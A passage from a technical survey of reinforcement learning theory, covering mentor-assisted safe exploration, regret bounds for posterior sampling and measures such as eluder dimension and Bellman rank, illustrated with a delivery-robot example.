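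The theorem's assumptions include smooth dynamics, known reward and safety functions, and a calibrated model, meaning one whose error bars contain the true dynamics. The theorem also assumes that the environment resets to a fixed state after every episode, so it does not cover a crash that ends all later episodes.

In simulations of a pole balancing on a cart, RHC-UCRL kept its cost below the limit of 30, while an unconstrained version kept breaking the limit after about 1,000 episodes. On a pendulum task, the unconstrained version earned more reward but stayed unsafe throughout the evaluation. These tests used a hand-tuned λ instead of the theorem's K^κ. Ganguly and colleagues leave achieving zero violation with sublinear regret to future work.

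### Asking a mentor

The "Heaven or Hell" argument depends on the robot seeing the same things in both buildings until it opens the door. A mentor who knows the buildings breaks this symmetry by advising the robot to open the door in one and not in the other.

Cohen and colleagues use this idea in an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The greater its expected information gain, the more often it defers to the mentor. They prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that Mentee's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. In a 10 × 10 grid with permanent traps, Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps. It outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also outperformed its mentor, which was given the traps' locations but otherwise moved at random.

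Mentee's guarantee has two gaps. First, it compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's current situation, so an agent already in a trap also satisfies it. Second, only the exploration is safe, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could generalise badly and destroy itself while acting on its own.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can ask a mentor for help. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs over all rounds. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the learner could learn if there were no danger, an algorithm can make both its regret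 and its rate of asking tend to zero.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to reward in MDPs without resets and with infinitely many states. At each step, the algorithm predicts what the mentor would do, then finds the nearest earlier state in which the mentor, when asked, took that action. If that state is more than ε away, the algorithm asks the mentor and follows the advice. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random moments to improve its predictions.

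This relies on an assumption called local generalization, under which using the mentor's action from a state s′ in another state s changes the probabilities of what happens next by at most L times the distance between the two states. Without an assumption of this kind, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for simple classes of mentor policies.

Regret here compares the learner's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state. A learner that falls down the stairs while its mentor stays in the corridor therefore pays for every later step. The algorithm's total excess risk over T steps shrinks as T grows. Since a catastrophe costs at most the remaining T steps, multiplying this risk by about T gives a limit on the regret. For states described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of questions are at most of order

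T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

up to logarithms and other factors. The table ignores these factors.

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the learner asks 1% of the time on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

The rate is slow because the learner has to cover an n-dimensional space with questions and learns only from the answers. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data would considerably reduce the number of questions.

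The mentor also limits what the learner can achieve. If the mentor doesn't know that the door leads to a better room, the learner has no regret for leaving it closed. If the mentor takes a dangerous action, the learner copies it. Plaut and colleagues report that Kosoy proved a stronger result in 2019 for finitely many states. In that result, the learner approaches the best possible reward even with a suboptimal mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

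The algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires a lot of computation. It also needs exact distances between states, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation without error. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem.

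## What does a regret bound averaged over a prior promise?

A prior assigns a probability to each possible environment before learning starts. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior, while frequentist regret is regret in one fixed environment. A bound on Bayesian regret limits the average regret if environments occur as often as the prior assumes. It guarantees much less about any particular environment, because even very large regret in an environment the prior makes unlikely barely raises the average. A preprint from September 2026 proves that for finite MDPs, posterior sampling achieves the best possible growth rate of Bayesian regret under any prior. The bounds in this section that hold in every environment apply only to modified versions of posterior sampling.

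### One sampled model per episode

PSRL (posterior sampling for reinforcement learning) starts with a prior over MDPs. Before each episode, the learner updates the prior with all its data, draws one MDP from the posterior and follows the best policy for that MDP until the episode ends. Malcolm Strens proposed the method as a heuristic in 2000, building on an idea William Thompson published in 1933. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) proved the first regret bound for it.

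For finite MDPs, the usual prior over transition probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter for each possible next state. Each update adds the observed counts to these parameters. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a parameter of 1 each for "open" and "locked", then finds the short corridor open on 28 of 40 trips. The parameters become 29 and 13, so the sampled share of open trips averages 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The long corridor has a known value of ½, so the robot takes it whenever the sampled share falls below ½, which happens about once in 174 episodes. PSRL thus follows each policy with the probability that it is best, given the prior and the data.

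Osband and colleagues consider posterior sampling more practical than optimism because the learner solves one known MDP per episode instead of searching a set of MDPs, and nobody has to design confidence intervals.

### Why the learner need not be optimistic

Let Ṽₖ now be the value of the policy πₖ in the sampled model. The regret of episode k has two parts:

V⋆ − Vₖ = (V⋆ − Ṽₖ) + (Ṽₖ − Vₖ).

Ṽₖ is the highest value any policy can reach in the sampled MDP, just as V⋆ is in the true one. An optimistic learner ensures that the first bracket is never positive. PSRL relies on a different fact. If the true MDP is a draw from the prior, then given the data so far its distribution is the posterior, and the learner draws its sample from that same posterior. Any quantity that depends only on the MDP and the data, such as the highest reachable value, therefore has the same average for both. The first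 bracket averages zero, so

E[V⋆ − Vₖ] = E[Ṽₖ − Vₖ].

For example, suppose the robot has tried the short corridor once and found the door locked. With a uniform prior, V⋆ and Ṽₖ both average 0.54. The robot takes the short corridor in a quarter of draws. In those draws, the sampled model predicts an average reward of ⅔, but the corridor yields an average of ⅓. This gap of ⅓ in a quarter of episodes gives an expected regret of 1/12. In the other draws, the robot takes the long corridor, and the predicted and actual rewards are both ½, but the robot still loses reward if the short corridor is better. The identity therefore holds on average but fails for many individual trips.

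The rest of the proof uses the simulation lemma and the pigeonhole argument, as the proof for optimism does. Confidence sets appear only in the proof. They depend only on the data, so the sampled MDP is exactly as likely as the true one to fall outside them. For any prior and for dynamics that are the same at every step, Osband and colleagues obtain a Bayesian regret bound of order S√(AH³K), up to logarithms. Looser confidence sets would worsen this bound without changing what the learner does, whereas UCRL2 explores more when its intervals are wider.

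### Optimism in every state at once

*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2017) improves this rate by a factor of √S, to √(SAH³K), for priors that assign an independent Dirichlet distribution to each state-action pair. Osband and Van Roy also argue that optimistic learners add up uncertainty too conservatively.

Suppose each trip in a lift takes the robot to one of 100 rooms at random, and each room pays 1 or 0 with an unknown probability near ½. After 10,000 trips, the robot has visited each room about 100 times, and its estimate for each is off by about 0.05. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so the estimated average over all rooms is off by only about 0.005. An optimistic planner that treats each room separately raises all 100 estimates and overestimates the average by at least 0.05. A sampled model draws the errors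 independently, so most of them cancel. Geometrically, the separate intervals form a box around the estimates, while the plausible combinations of errors form an ellipse. The optimistic planner picks a corner of the box far outside the ellipse. A similar loss occurs when the planner is optimistic at every step of an episode.

Osband and Van Roy also argue that any optimistic algorithm as statistically efficient as PSRL would probably require too much computation to be practical. UCB-VI weakens this claim for finite MDPs, because it needs little computation and reaches the best possible worst-case rate.

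Osband and Van Roy prove that PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most about twice the regret bound of any algorithm that optimises over a set of MDPs and has a proof of the standard form. However, this theorem does not transfer UCB-VI's rate to PSRL, because the optimistic values in UCB-VI need not be the values of any single MDP.

### From independent to correlated priors

Independent priors rule out much of the knowledge a prior could express. If one caretaker locks all the doors in a building, a locked door on the first floor should make the robot expect locked doors on the second. An independent prior cannot represent this connection, so a bound for such priors does not cover a learner that uses it.

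*Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2023) allows priors of any shape at each step, but requires the steps to be independent of each other and rewards to be independent of transitions. It uses an information ratio, the ratio of an episode's squared regret to the information the episode reveals about the environment. If this ratio never exceeds Γ and the learner can gain at most I information in total, the regret over K episodes is at most √(KΓI). This gives a rate of λH√(SAK), where λ, the value diameter, is the average difference between the optimal values of different states. λ never exceeds H + 1, and it is smaller when the learner can quickly get from any state to any other. The rate applies only when K is large enough, and how large depends on the prior. The proof also assumes that the posterior concentrates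 on the true environment.

Moradipari and colleagues also found an error in earlier work by Hao and Lattimore, who had replaced the space of environments with a finite set of representatives. The proof that such a set exists was incorrect, and Moradipari and colleagues construct the set differently.

Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, leave Hao and Lattimore's rate out of their comparison for this reason. They prove a bound for unmodified PSRL under any prior, with any correlation between states, actions, steps and rewards. Up to logarithms and a constant, the Bayesian regret is at most

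√(SAH³K) + S²AH².

The table compares the four results for S = A = H = 10 and a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lowest rate that any algorithm can guarantee gives a regret of 100,000 if the dynamics are the same at every step and 316,000 if they may differ.

| Year | Priors covered | Dynamics | Rate | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Any | Same at every step | S√(AH³K) | 1,000,000 |
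| 2017 | Independent Dirichlet | Same at every step | √(SAH³K) | 316,000 |
| 2023 | Independent steps, with further conditions | May differ | λH√(SAK), for large K | λ × 100,000, with λ up to 11 |
| 2026 | Any | May differ | √(SAH³K) + S²AH² | 416,000 |

In *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Bubeck and Liu (2013) proved a similar result for problems with a single state. They showed that Thompson Sampling has a Bayesian regret of at most 14√(AT) for any prior, and found a prior under which every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least √(AT)/20.

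### The empirical reference

The difficulty that Goo and Hong solve is in bounding the one-step error (Pₖ − P⋆)·Wₖ. Here Pₖ and P⋆ are the transition probabilities in the sampled and the true model, Wₖ and W⋆ are the optimal values of the next state in those models, and the dot means multiplying state by state and summing. Wₖ depends on the same random draw as Pₖ, so the two may err in the same direction. A bound that holds for every possible Wₖ handles this but adds a factor of √S.

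Goo and Hong insert the observed frequencies P̂ between the two models:

(Pₖ − P⋆)·Wₖ = (Pₖ − P̂)·Wₖ + (P̂ − P⋆)·W⋆ + (P̂ − P⋆)·(Wₖ − W⋆).

Suppose a step can lead to two rooms. The true probability of reaching the first is 0.5, the observed frequency is 0.55 and the sampled probability is 0.6. The rooms have values of 9 and 1 in the true model, and 10 and 0 in the sampled one. The error is 0.1 × 10 = 1, of which the first term contributes 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, the second 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, and the third 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

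The second term compares the true model with the observed frequencies, using values that do not depend on the data, so standard confidence-interval arguments bound it without the factor √S. The same holds for the first term, because the sampled model satisfies any condition based on the data with the same probability as the true model. The factor √S remains only in the third term, which is a product of two errors and shrinks faster than the other terms.

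To show that the third term stays small, Goo and Hong bound the total variance of Wₖ − W⋆ over an episode by 2H times the sum of the episode's one-step errors and its regret. The third term is therefore small whenever the learner is already doing well. This gives an inequality of the form R ≤ a + √(bR) for the total regret R, with a of order √(SAH³K) and b of order S²AH². Since √(bR) is at most (b + R)/2, R ≤ 2a + b. The extra factor of S is in b, which grows with K only through logarithms.

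For small K, however, b is the larger term. Ignoring logarithms, S²AH² exceeds √(SAH³K) until K reaches S³AH, which is 100,000 episodes in the example. The bound exceeds the trivial limit HK for at least the first S²AH episodes, or 10,000, whereas the best possible bound would do so for only SAH episodes, or 1,000. With the logarithms included and the unstated constants set to 1, the bound stays above HK for about ten million episodes.

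The theorem assumes that the learner draws exactly from the posterior and plans exactly in the sampled MDP. Exact sampling can be difficult for a complicated prior, and the proof does not cover the approximations people use with neural networks. Goo and Hong extend the argument to linear-mixture MDPs, where the transition probabilities are linear in a list of unknown parameters. The result is recent, and others have found errors in published proofs on this subject, which is a reason to wait for independent checks.

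### Large regret in unlikely environments

Consider a family of environments with prior probability p. The Bayesian regret is p times the average regret inside the family plus 1 − p times the average regret outside it. Regret is never negative, so the second part can only add to the total, and therefore

average regret inside the family ≤ Bayesian regret / p.

If the Bayesian regret is 1,000 and a family of environments has prior probability p = 1%, the average regret in that family may be as high as 100,000. It reaches 100,000 if the learner has zero regret in all other environments.

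Suppose the robot's prior gives a probability of one in a million that the short corridor is open on 75% of trips, and otherwise it is open on 25%. The long corridor again has a value of ½. PSRL draws the favourable model about once in a million episodes. If the short corridor is in fact the better one, the robot makes about a million trips through the long one before it first tries the other, and loses ¼ on each, for a regret of about 250,000. Finding the door open only triples the odds of the favourable model, so the next attempt comes after about another 333,000 trips. But such buildings have a prior probability of one in a million, so the first 250,000 adds only 0.25 to the Bayesian regret. An optimistic robot that ignored the prior would take the short corridor on its first trip.

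Dividing by p also means that a bound takes more episodes to become useful. With a rate of √(SAH³K), the bound for the family drops below HK only after SAH/p² episodes. With S = A = H = 10, this is 10 million episodes for p = 1%, compared with 1,000 for the average over the whole prior. Osband and colleagues prove that in any family with positive prior probability, the regret after T steps divided by T^α tends to zero in probability for any α above ½, but they do not show how soon.

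A single environment usually has prior probability zero, because a Dirichlet prior spreads its probability over a continuum. Even a small neighbourhood of that environment can be extremely unlikely. If the prior is independent across 100 doors and uniform over the fraction of trips on which each door is open, the probability that all 100 fractions lie within 0.01 of given values (away from 0 and 1) is 0.02¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁰.

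For the same reason, Goo and Hong's bound for every prior is not a bound for every environment. The prior can put all its weight on one environment, but a learner with that prior already knows the best policy. Changing the prior changes the learner, so the theorem does not bound a given learner's worst-case regret across environments.

Bayesian regret also averages over the randomness within each run. If it is 1,000, the probability of a regret above 20,000 is at most 5%, but that probability is over both the draw of the environment from the prior and the run. Jaksch and colleagues' bound for UCRL2 instead holds with probability 1 − δ in each environment separately.

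### Wrong priors

People often choose a prior for convenience, so the true distribution of environments may differ from it. Russo and Van Roy (2013) prove in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* that, for problems without state transitions, the average regret under the true distribution is at most the Bayesian regret under the assumed prior, multiplied by the largest ratio of an environment's true density to its prior density. If a type of building makes up 10% of real cases and the prior gives it a probability of 0.1%, the largest ratio is at least 100. The 1/p rule is the special case in which every real environment belongs to a family with prior probability p.

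If the assumed prior gives probability zero to environments that really occur, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Suppose an engineer chooses a prior that rules out the short corridor being open on more than 40% of trips. In a building where it is open on 75%, the robot never draws a model in which the short corridor is better than the long one. Like the optimistic robot whose interval was too low and too narrow, it never collects the data that would correct its mistake, and it loses ¼ on every trip. A prior that gives the higher frequencies even a small probability avoids this, although the robot may still need many trips to learn that the short corridor is better.

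In experiments, PSRL has performed well in environments that its prior did not favour. Osband and Van Roy tested it on chains of up to 100 states in which only the policy of always moving right earns anything on average. They used a uniform Dirichlet prior and chose the chains to be as hard as possible. PSRL found the best policy in every run. The number of episodes it needed grew roughly as the cube of the chain's length, compared with the fifth power for UCRL2. Osband and colleagues had earlier compared the two in a six-state environment where a swimmer must move against a current. After 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, PSRL's total regret was 69 and UCRL2's was 1,260.

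These comparisons favour PSRL partly because UCRL2's intervals are so loose. But Moradipari and colleagues cite a later comparison in which PSRL also outperformed UCB-VI and an optimistic variant of PSRL. The 1/p rule allows much worse results than PSRL had in any of these experiments, but they covered only a few environments, and PSRL could still do badly in others.

### Modified sampling for every environment

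To get a bound without averaging over a prior, the learner has to be optimistic again. One sampled model may underestimate the best policy's value, but among many samples from a deliberately widened posterior, at least one probably won't. If each draw had a one in ten chance of being optimistic, 44 independent draws would include an optimistic one with 99% probability.

Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, use this idea in environments without resets and with a finite diameter D. Their algorithm runs in phases like UCRL2. At the start of each phase, it draws a number of transition vectors proportional to S, up to logarithmic factors, for every state-action pair with enough data. The draws come from a Dirichlet posterior that the algorithm widens by dividing the counts by a logarithmic factor. It uses a simpler optimistic rule for pairs with little data.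 The planner then treats each draw as a separate action, so it can choose the most favourable one in every state.

The 2017 paper claimed a worst-case regret of order D√(SAT) for T of at least S⁵A, which would have improved on UCRL2 by a factor of √S. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* reports a mistake in the proof, which relied on a lemma that bounded the total error of observed frequencies independently of the number of possible next states. *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (Qian, Fruit and colleagues, 2020) shows that this error does grow with √S. With 101 equally likely next states and 10,000 observations, the absolute errors add up to about 0.080 on average, but the lemma implies that their sum exceeds 0.024 at most 5% of the time.

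*Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2022) gives a bound of order DS√(AT), the same as UCRL2's. Agrawal and Jia still see a computational advantage, since any standard planning method can solve the sampled problem. They do not know whether the extra posterior samples are needed for learning or only for the proof. Choosing the best draw in each state separately also brings back the kind of optimism that Osband and Van Roy criticised.

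For environments that reset, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (2022) also widens the posterior and draws several samples. It proves that, with high probability, the value estimates are at least as high as the true optimal values for every state, action and step. The rest of the proof follows the one for UCB-VI. Goo and Hong note that this method and another that uses a high quantile of the posterior achieve the best possible worst-case rate.

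Osband and Van Roy suggest that unmodified PSRL might also have a worst-case bound if its prior is spread widely enough, since it learned the best policy in all of their runs. Goo and Hong's theorem does not settle this, because its bound is averaged over the prior.

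## What must be assumed when there are too many states to count?

A learner that hardly ever sees the same state twice must use a class of models to generalise from the states it has seen. Assuming realizability, that the class contains the true environment, is not enough. The environment and the class must also limit how often a model that fits all the past data can mispredict the result of a new plan. Several measures describe this limit, and regret bounds that use them contain the measure and the logarithm of the class size instead of the number of states S. Nobody appears to have computed any of these measures for the large neural networks that practitioners use as models.

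### A million models and one hidden sequence

Suppose the delivery robot's state is a greyscale camera image of 64 × 64 pixels. With 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible images. The robot almost never sees the same image twice, so its counts stay at 0 or 1 and its confidence intervals never narrow. If the state instead consists of joint angles, the number of states S is infinite. Every bound that depends on S is useless in both cases.

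Supervised learning solves this problem by choosing from a class of models. If one of N candidate rules labels every example correctly, about ln(N/δ)/ε labelled examples are enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with an error rate below ε. For a million rules, ε = 1% and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,700 examples, however many possible inputs there are.

Reinforcement learning offers no such guarantee. Suppose the robot faces a combination lock like the one in the first section. It gets a reward of 1 for entering a hidden sequence of 20 left-or-right choices, and it gets no feedback before the end. The class contains one model per sequence, or 1,048,576 in total, and one of them is correct. A failed trial rules out only the model for the sequence the robot entered. If the hidden sequence is random, every learner needs about 524,000 trials on average to find it.

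Foster and Rakhlin give the general version of this result. For any S and H, there is a class of only S models with two actions in which every learner's expected regret is at least of order √(min{S, 2^H} · K), or of order K when K is less than min{S, 2^H}. The same construction gives this bound when the learner is assumed to represent the optimal value function or the optimal policy instead of the model.

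The difficulty comes from how little each failure reveals, not from the number of models. If a light goes out at the robot's first wrong choice, the class still has a million models, but each failure reveals the correct choice at one step, so the robot fails at most 20 times. A useful measure of difficulty has to distinguish a door with this light from one without it.

### Counting surprises

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, counts how often a learner can be wrong about a new input after being right about all the earlier ones. Take a class of functions, the true function f⋆ and an error size ε. An input x is independent of the earlier inputs if some function f in the class satisfies

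|f(x) − f⋆(x)| > ε, although Σ (f(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ))² ≤ ε² over the earlier inputs xᵢ.

The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is independent of those before it, maximized over f⋆ and over error sizes of at least ε.

Suppose a robot puts parcels of 1 to 10 kg on a conveyor belt. The belt may stop from some unknown weight upwards, or it may carry everything, which gives 11 possible functions. This one carries everything. If the robot tries 1 kg, then 2 kg, and so on up to 10 kg, every trial is independent of the earlier ones. After six trials, for instance, the belt could still be one that stops from 7 kg upwards. The eluder dimension is therefore 10. If the robot starts with 10 kg and the belt carries it, no other weight is independent, because every belt that stops at a lower weight would also have stopped at 10 kg. The eluder dimension describes the worst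 order of trials, and a sensible learner may need far fewer.

This measure takes over the role of the pigeonhole argument. In problems with a single choice per episode, Foster and Rakhlin show that an optimistic learner's regret is at most of order

√(eluder dimension · K · log(|F|/δ)),

where |F| is the number of functions in the class. For functions that are linear in d known features, the dimension is about d · log(1/ε), however many inputs there are. Once the robot has tried d sufficiently different inputs, it can predict the rest. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) applies the same idea to learned dynamics. It keeps every function whose predictions on the past inputs are close, in total squared difference, to those of the best fit. For kernel methods the dimension is equivalent to information gain, the measure in many bounds for continuous control.

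Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, find nonlinear function classes that have a small eluder dimension but would need exponentially more features to represent as linear functions, even after a monotone transformation of the output. They also prove that a single ReLU neuron, which outputs the larger of 0 and a weighted sum of its inputs, can have an eluder dimension exponential in the number of inputs. Such a neuron can output 0 for almost every input and a positive number only in a small region around one direction, so finding that region resembles finding the hidden sequence.

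### Mixtures of known models

A linear-mixture MDP makes a stronger assumption about the dynamics. The learner has d known models P₁, …, P_d, and the true transition probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs:

P(s′ | s, a) = θ₁P₁(s′ | s, a) + … + θ_dP_d(s′ | s, a).

Only the mixture weights θ are unknown. Suppose a robot has simulators for dry, wet and icy floors, and the real floor behaves like a fixed mixture of the three. The robot then has to learn only three weights, however many pixels its camera has.

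Value-targeted regression (Ayoub et al., 2020) learns the weights without predicting whole next states. After each step, the learner computes the average planned value of the next state under each known model, then fits the weights so that the weighted sum of these averages matches the value of the state it reached. If the known models give averages of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the target is 0.65 on average. The learner keeps all weights that fit these targets well enough and plans optimistically over them. It does not need to distinguish two mixtures that predict different next states of equal value.

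The assumption rules out any floor that is not a mixture of the known ones, such as a carpet. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Family Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Score Matching*, study a nonlinear counterpart, in which the probability of the next state is proportional to

q(s′) · exp(ψ(s′) · Wφ(s, a)).

The functions q, ψ and φ are known and the matrix W is not. This model includes the common robot model in which the next state is Wφ(s, a) plus Gaussian noise. Maximum likelihood requires the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, which is often hard to compute. SMRL instead fits the gradient of the log-probability with respect to s′, which does not depend on the constant, and finds W by ridge regression.

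With rewards of up to 1 per step, SMRL's regret is of order dH²√K, where d is now the number of entries in W. With 10 state variables, 50 features and 20 steps per episode, this falls below HK, the largest possible regret, only after about 10⁸ episodes, ignoring logarithms and constants. The result also assumes the learner can carry out the optimistic planning step, which may be hard to compute.

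### Bellman rank

The optimal value function assigns each state and action a value equal to the expected sum of the reward and the best value it assigns to the next state. The Bellman error of a candidate Q under a policy π is the average amount by which Q violates this equation at a given step when the learner follows π. The optimal value function therefore has zero Bellman error under every policy.

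At each of the H steps, these errors form a table with one row for each policy and one column for each candidate. The Bellman rank is the largest rank among these tables. If it is d, each policy and each candidate can be given a list of d numbers at each step, so that the error for any pair is the inner product of their lists. The learner never has to compute these lists, but their length limits how often a new policy can expose a new kind of error to d times per step, up to logarithmic factors.

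In the hidden-sequence problem, each wrong candidate predicts a reward for a different sequence, so its error shows up only when the robot enters that sequence or the correct one. The columns share no structure that would let one trial test many candidates. The table compares this problem with environments that Foster and Rakhlin analyse.

| Environment | Bellman rank | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite table | At most SA | 100 for S = A = 10 |
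| Transitions and rewards linear in d known features | At most d | 10 for d = 10 |
| Camera images, each from exactly one of Z rooms | At most Z, in a variant of the definition | 10 for 10 rooms |
| Linear dynamics with quadratic costs, d state variables and d actions | At most d² + 1 | 101 for d = 10 |
| Optimal values of states and of actions both linear in d known features | At most 2d | 20 for d = 10 |
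| Hidden sequence of H binary choices | 2^H − 1 | 1,048,575 for H = 20 |

In the row with camera images, the robot does not know which image belongs to which room. It may see an enormous number of images but encounter only ten kinds of error.

Foster and Rakhlin report that it is not enough to assume only that the optimal action values are linear, a weaker condition than the one in the row with two linear value functions. In some environments that satisfy this weaker condition, every learner's regret grows exponentially in the smaller of d and H. A learner could extrapolate from a few correct values, but learning those values may take exponentially many episodes.

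The algorithm BiLinUCB uses a low Bellman rank without knowing the factorisation. It chooses the candidate that predicts the highest value at the start of the episode and runs its policy many times. It then discards every candidate whose Bellman errors on the policies so far are too large. To find a policy within ε of the best, it needs on the order of

H⁴d² · log(|Q|/δ) / ε²

episodes, up to logarithms, where |Q| is the number of candidates. With H = d = 10, a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.7 billion. The number is far too large for a real robot, but it does not depend on the number of images.

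### Witness rank and the advantage of a model

The same test works for models instead of value functions. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, compare the next states and rewards that a candidate model predicts with those that the environment produces in situations that another candidate's policy reaches. They measure the difference with the test function that makes it largest. They use another candidate's policy because a wrong model can look right until the learner reaches a situation where its predictions fail. The witness rank is, roughly, the rank of the table of these differences. Sun and colleagues prove that it is never larger than the Bellman rank and can be exponentially smaller.

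Bilinear classes are a common generalisation in which the candidates can be models or value functions. They require that the amount by which a candidate overestimates the value of its own plan is at most the inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, one for the policy and one for the candidate. The learner must also be able to estimate these inner products for all candidates from data collected by the policies it has run.

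The gap between the two ranks appears in factored MDPs, where the state is made up of several variables and each depends on only a few variables from the step before. With 20 variables of four values each, there are about 10¹² states. If each variable depends on one other variable, and there are two actions and 20 steps, a table of all the local dependencies has 12,800 entries. Without this structure, the table would have about 3.5 × 10¹⁵.

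Sun and colleagues construct a family of at most 2^H factored MDPs. They give a model-based learner the class of models, and a model-free learner the corresponding class of optimal value functions and policies. The model-based learner finds a near-optimal policy in a number of episodes polynomial in H. A model-free learner with far fewer than 2^H episodes has, on some MDP in the family, at least a one-third chance of returning a policy at least ½ worse than the best. At H = 20, 2^H is about a million.

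The lower bound depends on defining a model-free learner as one that can access a state only through the values that the functions in its class assign to it. Such a learner cannot distinguish two states if every function assigns them the same values, even if the state variables would have given a model-based learner information about the dynamics. A richer function class can reveal the state and remove this disadvantage. With finite tables, the learner loses no information under this definition.

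The model-based learner also starts with more information, since its class must contain the whole true environment and not just its optimal values. In other environments this requirement is a handicap. Foster and Rakhlin point out that no small class of models exists if transitions are linear in known features of the state and action, but how each next state depends on those features is unknown. Value functions in this setting still have only d parameters per step. The separation is therefore a reason to use a model when a small realizable class of models is available, not a general ranking of the two approaches.

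### Optimism over a likelihood-based confidence set

*Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analyses perhaps the simplest algorithm that uses these ideas. The algorithm needs a finite class of models 𝒫 that contains the true dynamics, known rewards that total between 0 and 1 per episode, and the same dynamics at every step. Each episode has four stages.

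1. For every model in the class, the learner computes the log-likelihood of all its data, which is the sum of log P(s′ | s, a) over all observed transitions.
2. It keeps every model whose log-likelihood is within a margin β of the highest one.
3. It chooses the pair of a policy and a remaining model with the highest value.
4. It follows this policy for one episode and adds the transitions to its data.

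A margin of β = ln(|𝒫|/δ) keeps the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. A wrong model may fit the data better than the true one by luck, but the chance that it ever makes the data |𝒫|/δ times as probable as the true model does is at most δ/|𝒫|. Summed over the class, that chance is at most δ. For a million models and δ = 0.05, β is 16.8, so the learner discards a model once the best fit makes the data more than 20 million times as probable as that model does.

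Suppose there are only three models, in which the door in the short corridor is open on 75%, 50% or 25% of trips. The margin is then ln(3/0.05) = 4.1. If the robot finds the door open on 28 of 40 trips, the log-likelihoods are −24.7, −27.7 and −42.3. The robot drops the 25% model, keeps the other two and plans with the 75% model.

The optimism inequality and the simulation lemma still apply, so the regret of an episode is at most the sum of the model's errors along the robot's path. The confidence set limits these errors for past episodes. *Optimistic MLE* (2022), which uses the same kind of set for environments with hidden states, proves that if a model's likelihood is close to the true model's, the two predict nearly the same episodes under the policies the learner has already followed. The squared differences between their predictions, summed over all past episodes, are at most a multiple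 of the logarithm of the class size. In the example with a million models, and ignoring constants, a model still in the set can have been off by 0.5 in about 130 past episodes but not in 1,000.

This is not enough by itself, because the learner is about to follow a new policy. At the door with the hidden sequence, every remaining model has predicted all the past failures perfectly, and the one the robot picks is still almost certainly wrong about the next attempt. Wang and colleagues therefore use a version of the eluder dimension, d, that adds up absolute errors and takes into account which states the policies reach. It limits how often a model that fits the old policies can be wrong about a new one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after K episodes is at most of order

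√( (Var₁ + … + Var_K) · d · log(KH|𝒫|/δ) ) + d · log(KH|𝒫|/δ),

where Varₖ is the variance of the total reward under the policy of episode k.

With a million models, a million episodes of 20 steps, d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the variance is at most ¼ and the bound is about 9,500, ignoring constants. Episodes of 2,000 steps would raise it only to about 10,200, because the episode length H is inside the logarithm. If the dynamics and rewards are deterministic, the variances are zero and the bound falls to about 340, although the algorithm does not need this information in advance. For the hidden sequence, d is about a million, so the bound exceeds the trivial limit of one million.

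A general method can have a weaker guarantee on simple problems than a specialised one. For a table with 10 states and 10 actions, the logarithm of the class size is on the order of S²A = 1,000, the number of transition probabilities, and d is roughly SA = 100. The bound is then about 316√K, while specialised methods for tables achieve 10√K up to logarithms. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) gives the same loop for a general confidence set, so a better set for a particular problem can replace the likelihood rule without changing the rest.

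### When the best-looking plan is not worth trying

The measures so far give upper bounds on the regret of optimistic learners. A large value can mean that the problem is hard or that optimism is a poor way to solve it. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) distinguishes these cases because it also gives a lower bound on the regret of every learner.

Suppose the learner has an estimate M̂ of the environment and chooses its policy at random from a distribution p. An opponent then picks the true model M from the class. The DEC is the value of this game:

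dec_γ(M̂) = min over p, max over M, of E[ V⋆(M) − V(M, π) − γ · D²(M, M̂; π) ].

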